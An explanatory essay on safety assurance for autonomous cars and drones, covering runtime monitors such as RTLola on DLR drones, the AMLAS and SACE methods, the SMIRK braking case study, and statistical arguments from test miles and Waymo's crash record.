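Here *v*ᵣ is the rear car's speed and *v*𝒻 is the front car's. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *b*ₘₐₓ. During its response time *t*, the rear car accelerates at *a*, which is the worst thing its controller could do. It then brakes at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

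With both cars at 20 m/s, *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2, *b*ₘᵢₙ = 4 and *b*ₘₐₓ = 8 m/s², the terms are

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

If the gap falls below this, the monitor makes the car brake.

An assessor has to check the assumed braking rates. If the rear car can brake as hard as the front one, at 8 m/s², the required distance drops to about 13 metres. If worn brakes limit it to 3 m/s², the required distance rises to about 59 metres, and a monitor that assumes a *b*ₘᵢₙ of 4 m/s² would let the car get too close without raising an alarm. The front car could also stop faster than *b*ₘₐₓ allows if it hits something. A gap of 40 metres at 20 m/s is two seconds of driving, and other drivers may move into it. Less cautious values help the car fit into traffic, but the guarantee then covers fewer situations.

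### Monitors on German research drones

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has published some of the most detailed work on monitors for drones. With computer scientists at Saarland University, it first spent about a year applying the monitoring language Lola to its ARTIS research drones. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues report in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* that Lola at first lacked the decimal arithmetic and trigonometry the drone monitors needed. The monitor also shared a computer with the flight controls, so its memory use had to have a known limit.

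The successor, RTLola, handles measurements that arrive at different times. A specification has inputs, calculated outputs and triggers. This one would warn that the parcel drone is flying too high:

```
input height: Float32
output mean_height @1Hz :=
    height.aggregate(over: 5s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
trigger mean_height > 120.0 "Too high"
```

Once a second, the monitor averages the drone's height readings from the past five seconds and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 120 metres. Software translates the specification into a monitor and calculates in advance how much memory the monitor needs. It can also turn the specification into a circuit on a separate chip, so that the monitor takes no processor time from the flight controls.

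DLR and its partners have since written monitors for a range of hazards. One partner was the German aircraft maker Volocopter, whose cargo drone carries up to 200 kilograms.

| Hazard | What the monitor checks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The drone leaves its permitted area | Whether its path crosses any side of the boundary, and in later versions how soon it might | DLR helicopter, Volocopter cargo drone |
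| The position data deteriorate | The number of satellites, and whether GPS agrees with the motion sensors | DLR helicopter |
| The remote control fails | Whether a backup takes over within 200 milliseconds | Volocopter system |
| Someone transmits false aircraft positions | Whether a second sensor confirms them | Volocopter system |
| The drone strays or stops making progress | Its distance from the route and the time since the last waypoint | DLR test drone |
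| A learned detector reports a person who isn't there | Whether a laser scanner also finds an object at that spot | DLR test drone |

The boundary monitor has performed well at detection in replays of recorded data, where it could not influence the aircraft. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, replayed data from an earlier flight of the 85-kilogram-payload helicopter, and the monitor found all twelve boundary crossings. They also replayed GPS data recorded while people pushed the aircraft around an enclosed yard, where reflected signals distorted its measured speed. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS alone and 36 more because GPS and the motion sensors disagreed.

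The monitor did not control the aircraft in the Volocopter test flight either. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) sent its output to the ground station for the remote pilot and, in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, suggest automatic responses as a next step. Schirmer describes a later flight in which a drone had to pass ten waypoints in order. The drone stayed within 10 metres of its route, but the monitor reported that it reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last.

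In a project on cargo drones that carry up to a ton, Schirmer let a monitor end simulated flights. When the drone left its permitted area, the monitor triggered a controlled descent, which had to finish inside a buffer zone. Two winged designs came down by parachute and stayed within their 400-metre buffer in every run. A gyrocopter, which cuts its engine and sinks on a freely turning rotor, had a buffer of 1,200 metres and overshot it in some runs with a strong tailwind. The monitor had triggered the descent at the right time, but the engineers had overestimated the fallback's recoverable region. They could enlarge the buffer or forbid flights in such wind.

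In the most relevant test, a monitor checked a neural network that looked for people near a landing site. A 15.5-kilogram drone flew over mannequins, and the monitor accepted a detection only if a laser scanner had found an object in the same place within the past 200 milliseconds. Schirmer shows examples in which the monitor confirmed correct detections of mannequins and rejected a false one.

This check removes false detections, but it can't find a person the network has missed, and it discards a correct detection if the scanner misses the person. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of people. A drone that reacts only when both detect someone misses 1.99 per cent, which is worse than using either alone. Reacting when either detects someone reduces this to 0.01 per cent, but causes more unnecessary aborted landings. The second rule is clearly safer for the parcel drone.

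Simple monitors can contain mistakes too. Schirmer and colleagues checked ten monitor specifications that engineers had already tested with flight logs and simulations and believed to be correct. A program that proves properties of specifications found errors in four. One was supposed to warn of low fuel but calculated the share of fuel used instead of the share remaining, so a full tank counted as 0 per cent and an empty one as 100. The program took seconds for each request, which supports the claim that engineers can verify monitors more easily than networks. Engineers still have to do this verification, because ordinary testing had missed these errors.

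### The ASTM standard

ASTM International's F3269 is an aviation standard for this kind of design. The 2021 edition covers aircraft with "complex functions", a term that includes neural networks. As Schirmer explains, a safety monitor observes the complex function's inputs and outputs and switches control to a matching recovery function if the behaviour leaves its expected limits. The design separates assured from unassured data. The standard's appendix includes the architecture of the DLR cargo drones.

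Different phases of flight may need different recoveries, such as braking during take-off, a parachute in cruise and a second landing attempt after an abandoned approach. The switching rule must then never trigger two at once, since a parachute that opens during a landing approach could cause an accident. Schirmer's program can prove that a specification never triggers two recoveries at once, given stated assumptions about its inputs.

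A standard architecture gives developers and regulators a shared starting point, but the safety case still depends on the particular components used. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) makes this point about Simplex designs generally. A monitor and controller drawn as separate boxes are not necessarily independent, so the safety case has to cover everything they share, including sensors, power, processors and communication.

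### When the monitor and the planner fail together

Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of dangerous situations. If the two fail independently, the rate of dangerous errors that get through is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Now suppose both rely on one camera. Low sun blinds it in about half of the cases in which the planner errs, and the monitor misses all of those. The rate becomes

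10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is fifty times higher. The monitor now only halves the danger, although its average miss rate over all dangerous situations may still be close to 1 per cent. This is the shared-cause problem from the barrier calculations again, but here it affects the part on which the whole argument depends.

The relevant figure is therefore the share of the planner's errors that the monitor misses, which is very hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that this share is below 1 per cent, testers would need to see the monitor catch about 300 planner errors in a row. If the planner makes one error every 10,000 hours, that would take about three million hours of driving. Testers can create errors in a simulator instead, but then they have to argue that these resemble the real ones.

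Developers can reduce the dependence by building the monitor differently. Bansal and colleagues describe a monitor that uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm, with no learned part, to find obstacles. The algorithm is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, it would be certain to find a half-metre-high obstacle, perhaps a cyclist who has fallen, from 30 metres away. A car that starts braking after half a second, at 4 m/s², can stop within 30 metres from about 49 km/h. Above that speed, the guarantee no longer covers the cyclist.

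Their new design gives up some of this separation to improve performance, by letting the monitor use the lane markings that the learned system detects. Safety standards normally forbid this. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which the guarantee still holds, for instance when the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't use each other's outputs. But they count the two as independent even if both use the same sensor data, and dirt on a shared lens could affect both.

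The monitor has to be extremely reliable because a car meets so many hazards. Popov and colleagues modelled motorway driving using recorded traffic, and their inputs imply a hazard, such as a manoeuvre by another car, about every 22 seconds, or roughly 1.5 million over 9,100 hours. If one in a million of these hazards leads to an accident even though the car has perceived it correctly, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−1.46), or about 77 per cent. Popov gives about 0.8, although the labels of two failure rates appear to be swapped on the slide. He treats such accidents as failures of the safety monitor and finds that they affect safety more than anything else in the model.

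### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose it checks a car ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check in a million. That is about one false alarm every 28 hours. With the planner from the example above, it would stop the car without cause about 360 times for each real error by the planner.

Whether this matters depends on how dangerous a needless stop is. If more than about one in 364 needless stops causes a crash as serious as those the monitor prevents, the car would be safer without the monitor. The risk is probably far lower than that on an empty road, but it may not be in dense, fast traffic. False alarms had no visible effect on safety in Popov's model, but the model doesn't estimate how often a sudden stop causes a crash; its users have to supply that value.

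Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. DLR's GPS monitor warns of too few satellites only after more than twelve low readings within five seconds. But a car keeps moving during the wait, so it needs a larger gap. If waiting raises the response time in the RSS example from 0.5 to 1 second, the minimum gap grows from about 40 metres to more than 56. Asking the planner for a second plan, as Bansal and colleagues do, should avoid some needless stops, but it also takes time.

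### When there is no safe place to stop

A warehouse robot can nearly always stop where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, and a hovering drone can do so only until its battery runs out. A drone descending by parachute from 100 metres at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 12 metres per second carries it 240 metres in that time. That drift was acceptable for DLR's cargo drones because their routes avoided populated areas, but a parcel drone over a suburb would come down among houses and roads.

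Avoiding one danger can also use up resources needed to avoid the next. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most monitors check for local dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission within its remaining budget. The same check would help a drone, which might hover to let a helicopter pass and then lack the battery charge to reach its landing site.

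Sometimes every fallback breaks a rule. Schirmer describes a NASA architecture that uses what its designers call a "moral compass" to choose the best response when several monitors raise alarms at once. Making that choice requires comparing risks, which brings the difficulties of dynamic risk assessment back into the part of the system that was supposed to be simple.

On a motorway, a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 7.5 seconds, and then stands in a lane where the next car may arrive at 30 m/s. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually safer, but to get there the fallback has to find the lane markings, judge gaps in the traffic and steer for perhaps ten seconds. It therefore needs working sensors and much of the perception that the developer had hoped not to rely on. Engineers can provide several fallbacks, from changing lanes down to braking in a straight line, but each has its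 own recoverable region, and the more capable ones are harder to verify. If the lane-changing fallback uses a learned detector, the developer needs evidence that the detector is good enough.

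## Assuring the learned component through its data and training

Monitors and proofs reduce how much a safety case depends on a learned detector, but they rarely eliminate that dependence. Some engineers therefore argue directly for the safety of the learned component.

Developers choose the images, labels, training method and tests used to produce a network, and they can inspect and change all of these before the vehicle operates near the public. These checks are useful because nobody can tell from the network's weights which requirements it meets. If the parcel drone's detector misses people in dark coats, its developer can count the training images that show such people, add more, retrain the network and test it on new photographs. Better data can make these misses less frequent, whereas a monitor would only limit the harm they cause.

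### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York first published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to an imaginary car that must recognise stop signs. Each stage of AMLAS runs alongside development and produces one part of the safety case.

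| Stage | What the developer claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the vehicle places on it | Descriptions of the vehicle, component and ODD, plus the results of the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture what the vehicle needs | Expert review, or simulation of a vehicle whose component meets them |
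| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | A log of how the team made the data, and checks against the data requirements |
| 4. Training | The type of network, its settings and the training process are suitable | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent tests and, for some properties, proofs |
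| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the vehicle's requirements once installed | Checks of the hardware and software, integration tests, plans for monitoring |

For the stop signs, engineers consider how many misses per thousand miles would match a careful human driver. They also consider how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames will show each one and how much room the car needs to stop. From these they derive three requirements. Within 80 metres, the detector must find a sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames. It must report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 per cent of frames, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

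The second stage turns these three requirements into a measure that machine-learning engineers use, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The developer has to show that a detector with this score also meets all three requirements. That is hard because a detector can miss more signs and still keep its score by raising fewer false alarms.

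The score must also hold in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. The example divides these conditions into levels that give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every combination that can occur. A hundred images of each would total 172,800, without accounting for different roads.

The data stage involves many small fixes. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. Few images show heavy rain, so the team adds artificial rain. It also trains the people who draw the boxes and checks a random sample of their work. Some fixes need their own evidence. Artificial rain, for example, helps only if it affects the network as real rain does.

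The team keeps three sets of data apart. Developers train the network on one, compare candidate networks on another, and give the one they choose to independent testers, who use the third. If developers could adjust the network until it passed the final test, the result would be poor evidence of how it performs on new images. The testers also include unusually hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

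Installing the network on the vehicle can undo some of this work. The example car needs a lighter version of the software, which rounds the network's weights, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's own computer.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge several open questions, including how to define precise safety measures for a network and how to justify, on safety grounds, the properties required of the data. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before release.

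### The component within the whole vehicle

A developer using AMLAS starts from the vehicle's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. York's companion method, SACE, is used to produce those requirements. In version 1.1 (Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026), the developer starts with the vehicle's operating context and hazardous scenarios. The developer then writes a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the vehicle must behave to control those hazards, and divides it into requirements for smaller and smaller parts of the vehicle. AMLAS applies when one of those parts is a learned component.

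At each level, the developer must either show that a requirement is met or pass it down to the next level, and must also address new ways the design could fail. The parcel drone's rule against descending towards a person becomes a requirement on the camera system and then on the network. Without this chain, an assessor couldn't tell whether a detection rate of 99.9 per cent is safe enough.

SACE's separate claim about safety outside the ODD covers planned operation by a human as well as accidental departures. To support it, the developer has to:

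- assess what the vehicle might do outside the ODD
- show that the vehicle recognises the boundary
- show that it crosses the boundary safely in both directions
- define a minimum-risk strategy and show that the vehicle follows it.

Suppose the parcel drone's developer trained its detector only on daylight images, and a delivery runs late. The drone must notice the fading light before the detector becomes unreliable, abandon the delivery and fly home without descending over a garden. Good test results in daylight don't show that it can do any of this. If another network judges the light, the developer needs separate evidence that that network is reliable.

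SACE starts from a given definition of "sufficiently safe", and all its activities take place before the vehicle enters service. Version 1.1 mainly revises the stage on verifying the vehicle.

### SMIRK's requirements and data

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for a learned component, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of data. They believed it was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that helps a human driver avoid pedestrians, and it exists only in a driving simulator. It works in five steps:

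1. A radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects the detection if that part of the image looks unlike the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes as hard as it can.

The hazard analysis found two dangers: missing a pedestrian and braking when no pedestrian is there. A driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but cannot counteract needless braking, so the team added the filter to prevent it.

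Borg and colleagues chose very easy conditions for SMIRK. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK is not designed for people who are sitting or lying on the road.

The simulator produced all the images. It offered eight human figures, and the team sent each one on 616 walks, varying the speed, angle and distance. Five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, took the place of objects that should not trigger the brakes. The team split the data by figure, so the network never trained on the people in its final test:

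| Data set | Human figures | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a stricter split than shuffling all the images together, which would have put nearly identical frames of the same person in both training and test data. But it left only three people in the training data and three in the final test.

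### SMIRK's test results

Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran the final test on 208,884 images. It gave these results:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of all images within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
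| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because the total includes images without a pedestrian. The network with the filter detected a pedestrian in about 98 per cent of the images that show one.

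Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image runs, while the results table uses a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK with its filter reached 2.3 per cent, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. The network alone meets both limits, but without the filter it makes too many false detections.

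The filter cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues highlight the lower accuracy for children, which is mostly a problem beyond 80 metres. Their results for the only man in the verification data, the construction worker, are more worrying. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the filter added. SMIRK missed him in 3.8 per cent of his images, compared with 0.13 per cent for the businesswoman.

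The filter may have treated the road worker as an anomaly because nobody in the training data dressed like him, though the published results don't establish the reason. Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, so a single wrong decision about a road worker could stop the car from braking for him at all.

The team also tested the complete system. They chose 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction, so that every pair of values was covered. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before hitting her. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her.

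This last result is odd because a car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 metres away would have lost most of its speed, even with the pedestrian running towards it. The brakes probably had much less time than the starting distance suggests. The reported delay of zero doesn't rule out a late radar warning, because it measures only the time between the radar's first warning and the start of braking.

SMIRK never braked for a basic shape in 13 further scenarios. Repeating all the scenarios with small random changes also gave successful results.

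Borg and colleagues argue that this evidence is enough to show the learned component is safe within its ODD, but they state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated world contained hardly anything that could be mistaken for a person. The radar also had one signature for all pedestrians and another for all basic shapes, which may have made the system tests easier.

The project's openness is a considerable strength, because the team published enough detail for outsiders to find the construction worker's results and the conflicting limits. Companies may be reluctant to publish as much about commercial systems. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

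### From images to accidents

A vehicle's passengers and the people around it care about accidents per hour rather than errors per image. The stop-sign requirement would allow a detector to report a nonexistent sign in almost 1 per cent of frames, which at ten frames per second is about one false sign every ten seconds. The rest of the car can filter out a sign that appears in only one frame, but this works only if errors rarely occur in several consecutive frames.

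SMIRK's errors cluster. The same person in the same pose and light tends to cause the same error again. With the filter, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2 per cent of the relevant images within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, two or more would occur in about 0.37 per cent of five-image runs. The measured figure was 2.3 per cent, six times as high. For the network alone, it was about seventy times what independence would predict.

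Clustering also makes a large test set less informative than it looks. If *n* test cases are independent and come from the conditions of real use, then with 95 per cent confidence the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

For SMIRK's 208,884 verification images, this gives about 0.3 percentage points. But the images come from only 1,848 walks, and counting each walk as one case gives 2.8 points. For predicting how SMIRK would treat a new person, the sample is the three people in the images, which gives 71 points. More images of the same three people would not lower that figure, so the test provides almost no statistical evidence about new pedestrians.

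An accident rate also depends on how often the vehicle meets danger. Suppose a car finds a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours, and its developer wants it to fail to brake no more than once in ten million hours. It can then fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. SMIRK's 50 simulated encounters with pedestrians would support a failure rate below about 6 per cent if they were a random sample of real encounters, but they were not.

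Supporters of AMLAS can reply that the tests should be judged together with the safety case's evidence about requirements, data and training. Conventional software assurance also relies heavily on good process, and aviation's good record suggests that this can work.

For conventional software, however, decades of use provide evidence linking the development process to the result. Learned components have no comparable record, and the same process can produce different networks because training involves chance. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to train many candidates and choose among them. A good process also misses some mistakes. The SMIRK team formally inspected its requirements and data specifications, used independent testers and produced all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes, but the published safety case still contained the two conflicting limits.

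Strigini, Povyakalo and Bishop calculate that engineers who are already 90 per cent confident that a system contains no faults need much less failure-free operation to trust it. SMIRK's developers can't have that confidence, because they have measured the network's errors. They would instead need to argue that the errors are rare enough and that the rest of the vehicle can cope with them. Evidence about data and training can support that argument, but it can't establish the accident rate.

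### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA calls its version of this approach learning assurance. Between the usual steps of writing requirements and testing the finished system, the developer manages the data, trains and verifies the network, then installs it on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

This closely resembles AMLAS. EASA also expects developers to put numerical limits on how much worse a network could perform on new data than in tests. The formula above is a simple example of such a limit, and SMIRK shows how much the limit depends on what counts as an independent case. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not drones that make their own decisions without human oversight.

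The planned standard ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE is writing with the American engineering body SAE International, connects machine learning to the existing software rules. Its machine-learning process ends with an exact description of the trained network. Programmers can implement that description and trace every multiplication in their code back to it, as they would for ordinary software. But they can't trace the description back to a requirement such as "find the person", so the evidence that the network meets that requirement has to come from data and tests.

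In late 2026 the standard was still a draft, so developers could use it to plan their work but had no agreed standard to follow. Because the first edition leaves out the two strictest assurance levels, it would not cover a detector whose failure could bring down an airliner.

Drone developers also need places to gather evidence. In *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, Bolck, Merkli and colleagues argue that current risk assessment and certification need updating for drones whose behaviour is learned from data. They present LINA, a Swiss platform where developers can test autonomous functions under realistic conditions and regulators can learn from the results. Such a platform could address SMIRK's reliance on simulated images, which is one of its main weaknesses.

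### Driving systems that take instructions

AMLAS suits a detector with one task, but some newer driving systems do much more. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and explanations in words. A passenger might tell such a car to overtake, turn round or reverse.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, one of these models. They began with a conventional hazard analysis of nine situations, such as changing lanes, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and considered what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Because conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is safe.

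From this they developed two reusable patterns of argument, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation into smaller claims that evidence about the system can support. Both claims matter for safety, since a car that does not stop when a passenger sees a child and tells it to is as dangerous as one that reverses into a child on request.

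The patterns help developers organise the argument, but the evidence is harder to collect than for stop signs. "Overtake the van" may be safe on a straight, empty road and deadly before a bend, so testers have to judge each instruction in its scene. People can also phrase an instruction in endless ways, and phrasing has no list of levels like the one for rain. Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous and malicious instructions. So far they have applied their approach to one system in the CARLA simulator.

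*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of generative AI discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and often have no settled correct answers to test against. Suppliers may also update a model without the system owner's control. The paper covers AI systems in general, but a carmaker that builds on another company's language model faces similar difficulties. It can freeze its own copy to prevent unexpected updates, but it usually can't inspect all the text and images used to train the model, so it can't claim, as AMLAS requires, that the training data are relevant and complete. It loses much of the control that made arguing about data and training attractive, and has to rely more on testing the finished model.

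### Where the uncertainty comes from

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why safety arguments for these systems remain weaker than those for conventional ones. They analyse the underlying causes of uncertainty in the arguments and identify several extensions to conventional assurance. They propose combining these extensions in a single framework, which they expect only to "go some way" to reducing the gaps.

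SMIRK shows why a combination is necessary. More images of the same three people would make the measured error rates more precise but wouldn't show how the filter handles a fourth person. Adding a hundred new simulated people would help show that, but wouldn't address the difference between simulated and real roads. Even perfect footage of real roads couldn't settle whether the limit on repeated misses should be 1 or 3 per cent, because that depends on how quickly the car must react and how much risk people will accept.

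Some of the uncertainty can shrink once the vehicle is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes adjusting confidence in the argument during operation. In its common form, subjective logic calculates uncertainty as 2 / (*n* + 2), the same formula as in *CUBICS*. It splits the remainder (1 minus the uncertainty) between belief and disbelief in proportion to the successes and failures.

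If a detector finds the pedestrian in all 98 trials, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. If it then succeeds 95 times in service and fails 5 times, the additional evidence reduces uncertainty to 0.01, but the failures lower belief to 0.965. However, the vehicle can't record a missed pedestrian as a failure unless another sensor, a person or an accident reveals the mistake.

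## Measuring safety in operation

Sometimes only an accident reveals that a detector missed someone, so some engineers would rather count accidents than analyse detectors. They argue that if driverless cars crash less often than people do on the same roads, it matters less how the cars work inside. Society already treats human drivers this way. Insurers can see how often a driver's judgement fails, even though nobody can inspect it directly.

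A crash count also covers every cause, including hazards that nobody listed, barriers that failed together, mistaken requirements and errors that cluster on one kind of pedestrian. Unlike the other approaches, it needs no assumptions about how the vehicle could fail, and it measures the harm that the public cares about.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a car has a probability *r* of failing in each mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is

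(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*).

If that chance is only 5 per cent, a failure-free run would be a surprising result for a car that fails at rate *r* or more often. Testers can then exclude such rates with 95 per cent confidence. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, testers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. The table applies the formula to other rates, including a target of one accident in ten million flight hours for a drone.

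| Rate to exclude | Failure-free operation needed | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks |
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 4 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ drone accidents per flight hour | 30 million hours | 34 years |

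The times for cars assume an average speed of 25 mph.

These are minimum figures, because real fleets have failures. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, testers need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

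### Counting earlier evidence

The RAND formula gives the same result for a car carefully engineered over years as for one that nobody has examined. Bayesian inference can take the engineering into account. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But few assessors can justify all of those probabilities, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on these guesses.

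Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor. In the version presented in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only two things. The first is their confidence, *θ*, that the car meets an engineering goal of a death rate no higher than *ε*. The second is a lower limit on the death rate of any car, since even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the car.

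For driving without a death, that prior has only two possibilities. The car either just meets the goal, with probability *θ*, or is just worse than the rate *p* that the assessor wants to exclude. After *n* miles, the confidence that the car is better than *p* is

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)).

Setting this to 95 per cent gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*) / *θ*) / (*p* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and the goal, *ε*, at a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before testing that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. Their method and RAND's give the same figure when prior confidence is about 50 per cent.

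At 95 per cent prior confidence, the formula requires no driving, which is logically correct but shows how much the result depends on the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on evidence such as simulation, verification of the car's safety monitors, and how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be free of safety faults. Few similar systems exist for learned driving software, so a prior of 90 per cent would be hard to defend. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method as one way to turn test results into a claim in a safety case.

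A single death changes the calculation drastically. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. With a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the assessor needs 1.15 billion. The first figure is higher because the assessor's two statements allow the car to be almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is very unlikely with such a car, so it counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is safe.

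Popov considers the method too brittle for practical use. In his example of 500 miles with two accidents, its predictions were too pessimistic to be of much use. In the same example without accidents, they were slightly more optimistic than those of his own, more detailed model, so the method isn't always conservative.

Both the RAND formula and this method also assume that the miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that failures can allow confidence to grow. This is probably because a long run without failures could mean either that the car is reliable or that similar miles keep giving the same result, and a few scattered failures help to distinguish the two.

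### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now has enough miles to measure injuries well. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers, which gives these rates of involvement in crashes:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
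|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts every injury crash in which another road user or object made contact with its car, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked.

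The human figures required several steps:

1. Researchers took police crash records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. They counted the vehicles in each crash. An average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with a count of crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.
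3. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods.
4. They raised the injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

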